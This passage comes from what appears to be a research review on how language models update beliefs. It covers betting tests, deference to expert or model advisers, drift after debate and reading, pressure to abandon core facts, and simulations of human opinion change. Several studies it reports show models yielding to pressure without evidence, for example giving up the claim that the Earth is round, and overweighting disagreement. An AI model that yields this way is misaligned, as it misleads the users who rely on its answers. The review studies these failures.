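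At most 79 per cent of any model's bets were on the side that its stated probability favoured, and the GPT models bet on the other side more than half the time. Under the logarithmic payoff rule, most models' bets were further from the best bet than betting nothing would have been. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin, so arithmetic was not the obstacle for the stronger models. The bets were not random either, because each model mostly chose the same side under both payoff rules.

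Still, some of these models may have changed their estimates and bet accordingly. The betting prompt included an instruction to form an estimate before comparing it with the market. A model that first stated 0.47 and then arrived at 0.44 would be right to switch sides against a market at 0.454. Such reversals show that the model's belief is unstable, not that the model ignored it, and they are most likely when the stated belief is close to the market price.

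The results also seem to conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding that capable models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions well. But their main test was about the order of cases, and a model that consistently requires better odds than it should can pass that test and still bet on the wrong side of a particular price. Their models were also newer, and each case included the relevant facts, whereas a question about events in 2027 leaves a model more room to make a fresh guess. In the biochemical experiments, too, the beliefs in the reasoning traces agreed well with those implied by the models' choices.

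Updating beliefs coherently is different from acting on them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that an agent can truthfully report beliefs that break the laws of probability. A model might therefore fail the diabetes test but still bet exactly in line with the faulty probability it reached.

### An expert, a friend and another model

An experimenter can measure deference by keeping the advice the same and changing only who gives it. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets. In their first experiment, the prompt reported that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time for every group. When the group was nine experts, the models followed a wrong answer on 36.5 per cent of the questions in BoolQ, a reading comprehension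 dataset. When it was nine language models, the figure was 16.0 per cent. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

In the second experiment, the tested model saw opposite answers from a human and a language model. The researchers compared its response with the answer it had given without advice. On BoolQ, the model switched its answer in 7.12 per cent of trials when the prompt called the human an expert, and in 4.08 per cent when it called the human a friend. Across all three datasets, the word "expert" multiplied the odds that a switch went toward the human by 14.45. The label seems to have affected the direction of switches much more than their frequency.

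They are compatible because the 14.45 describes only the trials in which the model switched. With four models, 300 questions and two versions of each question, there were 2,400 BoolQ trials for each label. The published percentages imply the following counts:

| BoolQ trials | Human called an expert | Human called a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Switched toward the human | 156 | 39 |
| Switched toward the other model | 15 | 59 |
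| Did not switch | 2,229 | 2,302 |

Among the switches, the odds of moving toward the human were 156 to 15 for an expert and 39 to 59 for a friend. The odds for the expert were about 16 times those for the friend, close to the ratio for all three datasets. But when a model rarely switches, there are few cases from which to measure its preference.

The design also partly explains the low rate of switching. Each question appeared twice, once with the human giving the right answer and once the wrong one, so the human agreed with the model's original answer in half of the trials. The expert contradicted the model in only 1,200 trials, and the model switched in 13 per cent of those. When a friend contradicted it, it switched in about 3 per cent.

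Advice can also affect a model strongly without changing its answer. Bajaj and Tiganj measured the probabilities behind Llama 3.3 70B's yes-or-no answers. Even when the expert was wrong and the other model was right, the log-odds moved toward the expert by an average of 2.98, which multiplies the odds by about 20. After a shift of that size, a model that had favoured its original answer by 99 to 1 would still favour it by about 5 to 1, so its answer would stay the same.

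Trusting experts more than friends is sensible in general, and nothing in the prompt indicated that these experts were right only half the time. The experiment therefore shows how much weight the models give to a label, but not that they give it too much. The right weight also depends on what the model already knows. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the same advice can raise a model's accuracy on questions it would probably get wrong and lower it on questions it would probably get right. Deciding how far to defer based on the source alone was not the best policy for any of the nine models in that study.

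### A first answer and an adviser who disagrees

If the prompt states how reliable the adviser is, a researcher can calculate how far the model should defer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then presented an adviser, described as another language model with a stated accuracy of between 50 and 100 per cent. The adviser agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. In half of the conditions, the researchers also replaced the model's first answer with "xx". This removed the model's only record of that answer, which would be impossible with a human participant.

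Gemma 3 12B, the model the researchers studied most closely, changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1 per cent when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. Its confidence in the first answer also rose when it could see that answer, although it had received no new information. When the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model, it was no longer less likely to change it, changing 33.2 per cent of visible answers and 31.3 per cent of hidden ones. In a further experiment, on an easy task, the researchers replaced Gemma's first answer with a wrong one. It usually corrected the mistake, which showed that it wasn't just copying the answer it saw.

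Gemma also gave disagreement too much weight. With its first answer hidden, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have when an adviser disagreed, but only 1.095 times as far when the adviser agreed. Suppose Gemma is 0.80 confident and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. The prior odds are 4 to 1 and the advice favours the other answer by 7 to 3, so the posterior odds are 12 to 7 and Gemma's confidence should fall to about 0.63. A move 2.58 times as large would take it to about 0.37, and Gemma would switch to the other answer.

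Advice that is right half the time on a question with two options contains no information. Yet when such an adviser disagreed and Gemma's first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above about 0.77. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential. They also note that deference alone would be expected to make a model overweight agreement as well, which Gemma barely did. GPT-4o also overweighted disagreement, and it kept its first answer more often when that answer was visible. OpenAI's o1-preview also kept visible answers more often, but the researchers could not measure its confidence.

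Users who push back usually give no accuracy figure and often no argument. Pal and colleagues tested this kind of pushback by telling models, for example, that their answer was incorrect. On average across four datasets, GPT-4o kept 77 per cent of its correct answers and 60 per cent of its incorrect ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 61 and 27 per cent. A sensible model would also keep its more confident answers more often, and most did to some extent, but the result depended on how the researchers measured confidence. On a set of factual questions, Llama appeared to keep its least confident answers most often (a rank correlation of −0.891) when they used the probability it gave to its answer being true. The correlation was +0.636 when they used how often it repeated the same answer in 100 attempts.

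### Drift through debate and reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views before and after they talked or read. Some models debated moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns with a model that held the opposite view. Others talked for ten rounds with a model that used a chosen persuasive technique. In the remaining conditions, nobody tried to change the model's mind. The model answered 51 political questions before and after it either read texts of up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched those topics online. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which the choice of action implied a view, such as choosing a vegan restaurant.

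| Share of answers or actions that changed | Debate: stated belief | Debate: action | Reading: stated belief | Reading: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

GPT-5 changed its stated view even more often, 72.7 per cent of the time, when the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts. Stated views mostly changed within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A short test would therefore underestimate the effect on the model's actions.

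The debate figures don't show whether models drifted or responded to evidence. A good argument about a moral dilemma is a reason to change one's mind, and without agreed answers to such questions, we can't tell which changes were mistakes. Half of the questions were about whether to comply with a risky request. Geng and colleagues report that Claude often refused these requests and tended to convince its partner that they might be harmful, so some of GPT-5's changes may have been toward greater caution.

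The reading condition comes closer to drift, because the texts weren't addressed to the model. The models' stated views moved toward the politics of what they read. After GPT-5 read conservative texts, the conservative share of its answers rose by 7.2 percentage points, from 21.6 per cent. It fell by 1.4 points after progressive texts. The models leaned progressive at the start, so they had more room to move right. The change after conservative texts generally grew as the researchers increased the length of the reading from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens.

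Geng and colleagues tested whether specific arguments caused the change by blanking out the sentences most relevant to each question. On a selection of conservative texts and ten of the questions, Grok 4 changed its view 90 per cent of the time, both with the full text and with the 200 most relevant sentences removed. The researchers conclude that the overall framing matters more than particular information. But the ten most relevant sentences alone changed Grok's view 76.7 per cent of the time, and the top 50 did so 90 per cent of the time. For Grok and these texts, either the relevant sentences or the remaining text was enough to change its view, so the test doesn't show that information played a minor part.

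A rate of change is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the answer would change anyway. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question several times, so the larger shifts are unlikely to be random variation. However, that study used questions on which neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a contradiction, whereas people disagree about many of the political questions in Geng and colleagues' survey.

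Long contexts can also affect how well a model uses evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to repeated games and found that the coefficient fell as the games went on. Llama 3.1 70B's updates were about the right size at first but later too small. The order of evidence also matters, although it makes no difference under Bayes' rule, which multiplies likelihood ratios. In simulated trials in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), weak evidence that came after strong evidence sharply lowered the probability that models would convict, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule.

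### Pressure without evidence

Some beliefs should hardly change in conversation. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to make models abandon five of them: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They used up to 20 challenges in a single conversation, none of which offered evidence about the claim itself. Some challenges appealed to friendship and trust, some argued that the model only repeats its training data and cannot know anything, and others exploited earlier concessions or accused the model of evasion.

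All eight models in the first round, which were available in October 2025, gave in, usually within three to eight turns. GPT-4o went on to describe a sun that circles overhead like a lamp. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test on eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some resisted the appeals to friendship that had worked before, but each eventually gave in on at least one conversational path, typically after conceding that it could not verify its own reasoning.

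Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving in if it did so even once. If a model gave in 10 per cent of the time and the runs were independent, it would do so at least once in five runs 41 per cent of the time. The results therefore show that these failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers also counted suspending judgement as giving in, though it is very different from declaring the Earth flat. A model that accepted the sceptical argument might consistently suspend judgement on everything, but it would have no reason to accept the user's claim, because the argument casts just as much doubt on that.

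Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models did not protect these claims as people protect core beliefs, the ones that many other beliefs depend on. They did not run the same conversations about less central beliefs, so the models may still protect the central ones more. They excluded answers that a model openly framed as hypothetical, but a model that plays along without saying so would look the same as one that had changed its mind. To check, an experimenter could ask the model in the same conversation to plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago and see whether it planned the route for a round Earth.

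### The comparison with human conservatism

The small updates that Imran and colleagues found look like the conservatism that Edwards measured in people. In log-odds, most of his participants moved 25 to 41 per cent as far as the poker chips justified, and the models' slopes range from about 0.30 to 0.48. Similarly, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that participants who judged an AI system's accuracy moved about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes.

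But the two standards differ. Edwards compared people with the true odds, so someone who underestimated how informative a red chip was would count as conservative. Imran and colleagues compared each model with its own likelihoods, so a model could misjudge the evidence and still get a slope of 1. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) applies the second standard to both people and models, repeating earlier human experiments with GPT-4o and Claude. In one experiment, the models' posteriors matched those implied by their own answers about as well as people's did. In another, over 95 per cent of the models' likelihood ratios were infinite, meaning that the models gave the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' rule then requires certainty whatever the prior, so a model can follow it without weighing the evidence against its prior.

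Gemma's tendency to keep its own answer when that answer is visible also appears in people. Kumaran and colleagues compare it to an experiment in which people first judged the general direction of a field of moving dots and then estimated the exact direction. The participants' estimates leaned toward their first judgement. This tendency differs from Edwards's conservatism, because Edwards's participants had made no earlier choice to defend.

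The models' strong reaction to disagreement is the opposite of what people usually do. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes how people who receive advice often revise their first judgement only partially, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. The biochemical models also over-reacted to their first results rather than revising conservatively.

In an ordinary conversation, a model can see its first answer while someone disagrees with it, so both of Gemma's biases operate together. Gemma was too attached to its own answer and too easily moved by disagreement, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. Its final confidence in its first answer was only 0.086 too high on average, which would look like mild human conservatism to an experimenter who tested only this condition.

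## Experiments in which models play a particular person

A model given the news about Anna with no other instructions will usually try to work out what is true or what follows. A model answering as Maria, the night nurse, instead has to use folk psychology to predict what Maria would conclude. Maria has presumably seen many worried people get through a shift calmly, so she might think of coping strategies straight away, and she might trust her own impression of Anna over a friend's.

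The framing may not have this effect. A model could give its own best answer and only phrase it as a nurse would. It could also rely on a stereotype of nurses, which may be far from what any actual nurse would say. Either answer could sound convincing, so researchers have to compare the model's answers with those of real people who had the same information.

A prompt can put the model in Maria's place ("You are Maria. What do you now think?") or ask about her from outside ("What will Maria think?"). A model that plays Maria by predicting her reaction should give the same answer to both. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the first prompt replaces the usual assistant with another character, who may not react as the assistant would have predicted.

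### The original poster and the observer

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tried both framings on arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to challenge it. When a reply changes the original poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". The researchers made 3,016 pairs of replies from 2,262 posts. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had won a delta. The researchers excluded deltas awarded after further discussion, so each winning reply had persuaded the poster on its own and the model could read all of it.

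In the first-person version, the prompt told the model that it had written the post, showed it one reply and asked whether the reply had changed its view. A substantial adjustment counted as a change. In the observer version, the prompt described the model as an impartial observer and asked it to predict whether the reply had changed the poster's view. The rest of the wording was almost identical. Eight models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5, judged every reply separately. The prompts did not mention that half of the replies had changed the poster's view.

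When they played the original poster, the models agreed only slightly with the real posters. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of replies on which the model and the poster agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Because half of the replies had won a delta, a model that ignored their content would be right half the time, however often it predicted a delta. So pₑ is 0.5, and a model with an error rate of e has a kappa of (1 − e − 0.5) / 0.5, or 1 − 2e, which is zero for random guessing. GPT-5.5 had the highest kappa, 0.178, with an error rate of 41.1 per cent, and GPT-4o-mini had the lowest, 0.079.

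The models had similar error rates but made very different errors. The published figures imply the following rates for three of them:

| Model and framing | Said yes to replies that won a delta | Said yes to replies that did not | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 as the poster | 38.2% | 26.8% | 0.114 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 as the poster | 56.6% | 43.6% | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the poster | 84.0% | 75.2% | 0.088 |
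| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as an observer | 23.6% | 17.2% | 0.064 |

Because half the replies were successful, kappa also equals the difference between the first two columns. GLM-4.7 resisted most arguments and Gemini accepted most of them, but both were poor at identifying which replies had succeeded. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B also tended to resist arguments, while GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B tended to accept them. Similarly, models tested on Belief-R differed a lot in how readily they withdrew a conclusion, but much less in whether they withdrew the right ones.

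As observers, all eight models said yes less often and became resistant. Gemini changed the most. It said yes to 79.6 per cent of all replies as the poster and 20.4 per cent as an observer, so it must have changed its verdict on at least 59.2 per cent of them. It changed about 59 per cent, so nearly every change was from yes to no. Gemini seems to have judged the replies in much the same way under both framings but set a far higher threshold for saying yes as an observer.

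Playing the poster and predicting the poster are therefore different tasks for these models. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model concedes more readily when an argument addresses it directly, which fits Gemma's overreaction to an adviser who disagreed. But the observers may also have had a sensible reason to say no, since anyone who thinks strangers on the internet rarely change each other's minds should predict that most replies will fail. People usually show the opposite asymmetry, the third-person effect, in which they think persuasive messages influence others more than themselves.

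### What persuaded the posters and the models

Chen and colleagues also examined which features of a post or reply were associated with a changed view. They ran one regression on the posters' decisions and another on the first-person judgements of all eight models. An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was associated with more changed views, and a ratio below 1 with fewer.

| Feature | Odds ratio, posters | Odds ratio, models |
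|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply contains links | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Reply uses different words from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Reply uses definitive words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reply uses "we" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |
| Post uses "I" and "my" | 0.99 (not significant) | 1.16 |
| Reply uses bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.05 |

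The fourth row shows the clearest difference. Posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced material their post had not covered, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the post.

The models also said yes more often when the post contained many uses of "I" and "my". Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat such wording as a sign of a personal opinion that is open to change. The real posters' use of these words had no reliable connection with whether they changed their minds, though the assumption is reasonable folk psychology. The effect was stronger when the models acted as observers, even though this framing brought them closer to the posters on most other features. For example, long posts no longer reduced their yes answers as much.

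The evidence for formatting is weaker. Chen and colleagues list it among the things that sway models more than people, but the odds ratios for models and people are almost the same. Only the models' ratio was statistically significant, and the regression for models had eight times as many judgements as the one for people.

The researchers had another model, GPT-5.1, label whether each reply appealed to reason, emotion or credibility. Purely emotional replies persuaded the posters 41.7 per cent of the time and the models 24.3 per cent. The gap is large, but only about 60 of the 6,032 replies were purely emotional. Chen and colleagues also conclude that models give too much weight to credibility, because replies that combined all three appeals persuaded the models 65.9 per cent of the time and the posters 57.1 per cent. Replies that relied on credibility alone persuaded both about 30 per cent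 of the time, so the evidence for this conclusion comes from replies that also made other appeals. Whether the post was about a fact, a value or a policy made no difference to agreement.

### How low the agreement really is

Chen and colleagues did not ask people to predict the posters' decisions, so it is unclear whether a kappa of 0.178 is poor by human standards. A poster knows things that the post doesn't mention, such as how strongly they held the view and whether they had already heard the argument. The dataset doesn't include this background, so some of the disagreement between the models and the posters may come from decisions that no one could predict.

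The posters' decisions are also an imperfect record of what persuaded them. A poster may not have read a reply that got no delta, or may have changed their mind only after a longer exchange. Suppose a fifth of the unsuccessful replies would have changed the poster's view if the poster had read them, and GPT-5.5 said yes to these as often as to the replies that won a delta. The observed gap of 17.8 points between its two rates would then be 80% of the true gap, which would be about 22 points. Unread replies could therefore make the models look somewhat less skilled than they are, but they would have to be extremely common to explain a score this low.

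The posts and replies come from a public collection compiled in 2016, so the models may have seen some of them in training, together with the deltas. Any such exposure should have raised the models' agreement with the posters, which makes the low scores more striking.

### A simulated counterpart for each participant

An experimenter can give the model more information by collecting the human data first. For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the UK, 391 of whom completed the survey on time. Each participant rated statements about universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs in football and weight-loss drugs on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), then rated each statement again after reading three ChangeMyView comments on its topic. This produced 1,173 pairs of before-and-after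 ratings.

Six models then simulated each participant. For each topic, the prompt contained the statement and comments that the participant had seen, their first rating, how familiar they were with the topic, and a persona built from their demographic details and a short personality test. The model had to predict the second rating and give a reason for it in the participant's voice.

| Model | Average difference (participant minus model) | p-value | Mean absolute error |
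|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | below 0.001 | 0.903 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.073 | 0.017 | 0.726 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.058 | 0.058 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.055 | 0.082 | 0.741 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.021 | 0.520 | 0.643 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.011 | 0.752 | 0.819 |

The first column of figures shows whether each model's predictions were too low or too high on average. Because they tested six models, Pohl and colleagues required a p-value below about 0.0083 to count a bias as reliable, and only Llama's met that threshold.

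A small average difference doesn't mean that the models predicted individual participants well. Suppose that one participant ends up at 2 and another at −2, and a model predicts 0 for both. The differences are 2 and −2, which average to zero even though the model was wrong by two points both times. The mean absolute error, which ignores the sign of each difference, would be 2. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference of the six models but the second-largest mean absolute error. Opposite errors also cancelled out between topics. When the researchers looked at topics and sets of comments separately, they found differences that the overall averages had hidden.

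Even the absolute errors need a baseline. A program that repeated each participant's first rating would have an error equal to the average size of the participants' changes. An error of 0.64 would be good if participants moved by a whole point on average, but worse than this baseline if they moved by half a point.

Within the same family, larger models generally had smaller errors. Across families, though, a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it simulated people. In additional tests, Gemma 4 31B reached 0.69, close to the result for Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model.

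### Too many small changes

The range of second ratings from all six models differed from the participants'. Most of the models predicted too many neutral ratings and too few strong ones. Participants often kept their first rating, and when they changed it, they tended to move further than the models predicted. The models changed the rating more often than participants did, usually by a single point.

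Pohl and colleagues suspect that a model trained to follow instructions will tend to make a change when the prompt gives it the option, though they did not test this. If so, asking a model "What does Maria now think about Anna?" may itself encourage a revision. The small models that Dhanda tested made the opposite error, keeping conclusions that had lost their support. A model may make both errors, changing its ratings on an opinion scale too easily but keeping a conclusion after someone removes a premise it depended on.

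The wording of a statement also affected the models' updates. Half the participants saw a statement that everyone should receive a basic income, and half saw the opposite statement. Support for a basic income fell by 0.43 points in the first group and 0.36 in the second. Gemini 3 Flash predicted falls of 0.54 and 0.05, and Claude Opus 4.6 predicted 0.50 and 0.13. Compared with the real participants, the simulated ones moved away from whichever statement they had seen.

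Participants also ranked the three comments by how convincing they were, and the models tried to predict these rankings. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual rankings was between −0.036 and 0.020, where 0 means no relation. Participants disagreed widely, and some ranked first a comment that others ranked last. The models tended to rank the same comments high or low whichever participant they were simulating, as one would expect if they ranked the comments by their own assessment and took little account of the participant.

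In a second one-to-one experiment, models again changed their ratings more than people did, and they conformed more to the group. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) used data from 341 people who had rated the truth of statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, seen other people's ratings, and then had a chance to revise their own. Twelve models simulated these people from their demographic details and personality scores.

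Proma and colleagues measured conformity as the correlation between how far a person's first rating was from the average of the others they saw and how far the person then moved. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight. Part of the difference may be an artefact. The researchers calculated both quantities by subtracting the first rating, so random variation in that rating produces a positive correlation even if nobody conforms, and they used a setting that made the models' answers more random.

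### The starting view and the persona

Pohl and colleagues' simulations depended heavily on the participant's real first rating. In a further test, the models had to guess that rating from the persona and the participant's familiarity with the topic. The range of first ratings from all six models differed from the participants', again with too few strong opinions. When the models predicted the second rating from their own guess, every one showed a clear bias. Proma and colleagues' models also had to supply the first rating themselves, and the best reached a correlation of only 0.31 with the participants.

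This matters for simulations of social networks, in which many simulated people exchange messages over several rounds. Even if researchers base the first round on real opinions, each later round starts from the model's own output. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may therefore accumulate, a problem they call simulation drift.

For three of the models, the researchers removed the demographic details, the personality scores or both, and found no consistent effect on the average difference. For GPT-5 Mini, the difference was 0.011 with the full persona and −0.005 with both removed. On its own, this is weak evidence that the personas contributed little, because a persona could help a model tell participants apart without changing its average error. Similarly, GPT-5 Mini could have almost no average error and still predict individuals poorly.

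A separate analysis gives a better reason to doubt that personas help. Hardly any demographic or personality measure predicted how the participants changed their views, so a model could not have gained much from having this information. Some models relied on it anyway. Agreeableness predicted the updates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B, and ethnicity and education predicted those of GPT-5.2. Agreeableness made no noticeable difference among the participants, though it is plausible that agreeable people are easier to persuade. As with the posts full of "I" and "my", the models seem to have applied a common assumption that didn't fit the people they were simulating.

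The ChangeMyView comments in this experiment were public too, and the models may have seen them in training along with other users' reactions. Pohl and colleagues argue that this should make the simulations more human-like, so the failures are stronger evidence and the successes are weaker evidence. However, the participants' ratings were new, so no model could have memorised how a particular participant responded.

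### Changing a character with a prompt or with training

Describing a person in a prompt may affect a model's words without giving it that person's outlook. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play characters whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus, such as Aristotle, who held that the Sun goes around the Earth. They used probes and behavioural tests to check whether this also changed the models' internal representation of what is true. Prompting changed what the models said but had little effect on that representation. Some kinds of further training changed it more. If a model answers as Maria and then revises the answer, it may therefore be portraying a change in Maria's beliefs without changing its own representation of what is true.

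Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, compared prompting and training more directly. They used 96 everyday situations, each with six possible replies that expressed different beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable. They trained ten models on short reactions to other events, all written from the viewpoint of someone who held one of these beliefs. After training, the models chose replies expressing that belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, even when asked about things the training had not covered, such as how they would cope or what they would remember.

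A persona description in the prompt also shifted the choices, but the estimated effect fell from 0.28 to 0.02 once the researchers accounted for how similar in meaning each reply was to the description. The effect of training remained after the equivalent adjustment. So the description may mostly have made the model favor replies that resembled it. If the same holds for Maria, a sentence about her calm colleagues would make the model more likely to mention calm colleagues, but it wouldn't give the model a general view of worry that also shaped her other answers.

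Characters can also act against their stated beliefs. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach? (2025)* compared agents' stated beliefs with their behavior in the Trust Game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, who may return some. The two were systematically inconsistent, and giving the agents a belief in the prompt tended to make this worse. A simulated person might therefore say it has changed its mind but act as before.

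### Doctors who disagree about one patient

A prompt can also assign a profession. In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play four kinds of doctor in an invented case of a child who suddenly developed severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. Real specialists have argued for decades over whether infections can trigger such symptoms. Between consultations, the researchers privately asked each simulated doctor what it believed.

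The doctors interpreted the same initial record differently. The neurologist thought that infections were too common to prove anything, while the rheumatologist found the idea plausible because other illnesses can follow infections. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that a role activates assumptions the model picked up in training. The prompts also supplied some of these assumptions. For example, one paediatrician who began as a sceptic had been given a persona that described a doctor wary of overdiagnosis and listed relevant papers, with a note that one of them "reinforces your caution".

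The researchers then changed the order in which the child saw the neurologist, the psychiatrist and the rheumatologist, with visits to a paediatrician before, between and after them. They tried all six orders, ran each three times, and scored belief in an infectious cause from 0 to 10. The paediatricians' scores generally rose over the 16 consultations. Among the specialists seen first, only the rheumatologist significantly raised the next paediatrician's score. Rheumatologists were more convinced when the child had come from a neurologist than from a psychiatrist.

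These order effects would violate Bayes' rule only if the evidence had been the same in every order, and it was not. Test results entered the record only after a doctor requested the test, so changing the order of specialists could change which results the paediatrician read. Each specialist also added notes, which later doctors could reasonably treat as expert opinion. The experiment shows that the order of consultations affected the outcome, but not that the simulated doctors revised their beliefs irrationally.

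More surprisingly, the paediatrician's answers depended on how the private question was worded. When Moore and colleagues asked whether it was sceptical, neutral or convinced about an infectious cause, it remained sceptical through the tenth consultation. In an otherwise identical run, they first asked for a list of likely diagnoses, and by the second consultation the paediatrician named PANS, a syndrome of sudden psychiatric symptoms, as the most likely. The researchers call this "Sherlock mode", because the model seemed to stop playing the cautious paediatrician and reason as a detective.

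The two answers conflict less than the name PANS suggests. PANS can have several kinds of trigger, so a doctor can diagnose it and still doubt that an infection was the cause. A doctor can also think a diagnosis is the most likely of ten and still be sceptical about it. When the researchers asked for both answers in one prompt, the paediatrician stayed sceptical until at least the tenth consultation and was convinced by the fifteenth. Still, a single question is an unreliable measure of what a character believes if another reasonable question gives a different impression.

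Some of the simulated doctors' beliefs were hard to change. The neurologist kept wrongly citing a 2008 study as refuting the infection hypothesis. Counterarguments had limited effect, but an invented article attributed to the American Academy of Pediatrics shifted the doctors' views. Real doctors might respond to authority in the same way, but Moore and colleagues did not give the case to real doctors. Their results therefore show how the simulated doctors differed from one another, but not whether each one resembled its human counterpart.

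### The objection that plausible answers are not enough

All of these experiments compare models' answers with people's. In *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that matching people's answers would not be enough even if models managed it. A simulated resident who says "I support the new cameras" may sound right, but a city council wants to know what would change the resident's mind, and that depends on why they support the cameras. A model with no organised set of reasons behind its answer can't reliably predict what the resident would think under a different policy.

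Li and colleagues propose interviewing people about their reasons and turning the interviews into diagrams of causes and effects. In their example, a person thinks that more transparency about how a city uses surveillance footage would reduce worry about privacy, and that this worry leads people to oppose surveillance. To simulate the person's response to a new transparency rule, the program sets transparency to "high" and recalculates everything that depends on it. The probability of worry about privacy falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the probability of opposition from 0.7 to 0.2. Anyone can follow the steps and see which link produced the change. These numbers illustrate the method and do not come from an experiment.

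One objection is that real people are inconsistent, so a model with a consistent set of beliefs would be less human. Li and colleagues reply that they do not ask for perfect consistency. A person's contradictions usually have a history, such as conflicting loyalties, and a good simulation should show how the person came to hold both views and when one would override the other.

Another objection is that people also make up reasons after the fact. Li and colleagues answer that human explanations, however imperfect, still draw on memory, values and ideas about causes. This reply is weaker, because the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment gave sensible reasons that were unrelated to what had influenced them. A diagram built from interviews could have the same fault, since it records the reasons people give. It might predict how Maria would justify a change of mind better than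 it predicts whether she would change it.

Their central point does not depend on that reply, and Pohl and colleagues' results support it. GPT-5 Mini almost exactly matched the participants' average second rating, but it often got individual ratings wrong and could not predict which comments people found convincing. A city council that relied on the average could not tell which argument had changed people's minds.

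### Contradictions put to a character

The role-play experiments so far have used opinions, ratings and diagnoses. No published experiment appears to give a model a problem like Elio and Pelletier's, with a rule, a fact and new information that contradicts them, and ask it to answer as a particular person.

*Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs (2026)* comes closest. It had thirteen models write explanations that made two apparently contradictory statements compatible. A judge model counted an explanation as successful if it and the first statement together implied the second. The task resembles the one Vasileiou and Yeoh describe, in which people explained surprising news and mostly cast doubt on the rule. But the models had to preserve both statements, so the results don't show which one they would give up. The models also did not play a particular person.

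In the opinion experiments, Pohl and colleagues' models failed when they had to guess a participant's starting view. Contradiction problems like Anna's would avoid this difficulty because the experimenter supplies the starting beliefs. People would still differ in how plausible they found the rule about worry, so the experimenter should record this before presenting the contradiction and include it in the prompt.

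The experimenter could then give the model the same problem with no role, in the role of each participant, and as an observer predicting each participant's answer. Most people amend the rule, so if role-play only made the model amend it more often, the model would be closer to the typical human answer but would not have shown that it understood Maria in particular. To show that it understood individuals, it would have to amend the rule for the participants who amended it and drop the fact for those who dropped it.

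## Comparisons of direct and chain-of-thought prompting

Researchers test how written reasoning affects a model's answers by asking the same questions with and without an instruction to think step by step. On Belief-R, the instruction helped some models and hurt others. Chan, Chung and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison in *MuSeToM*, using 18 models and a different kind of problem. The model reads a story in which someone notices something, then judges whether that person changes a belief.

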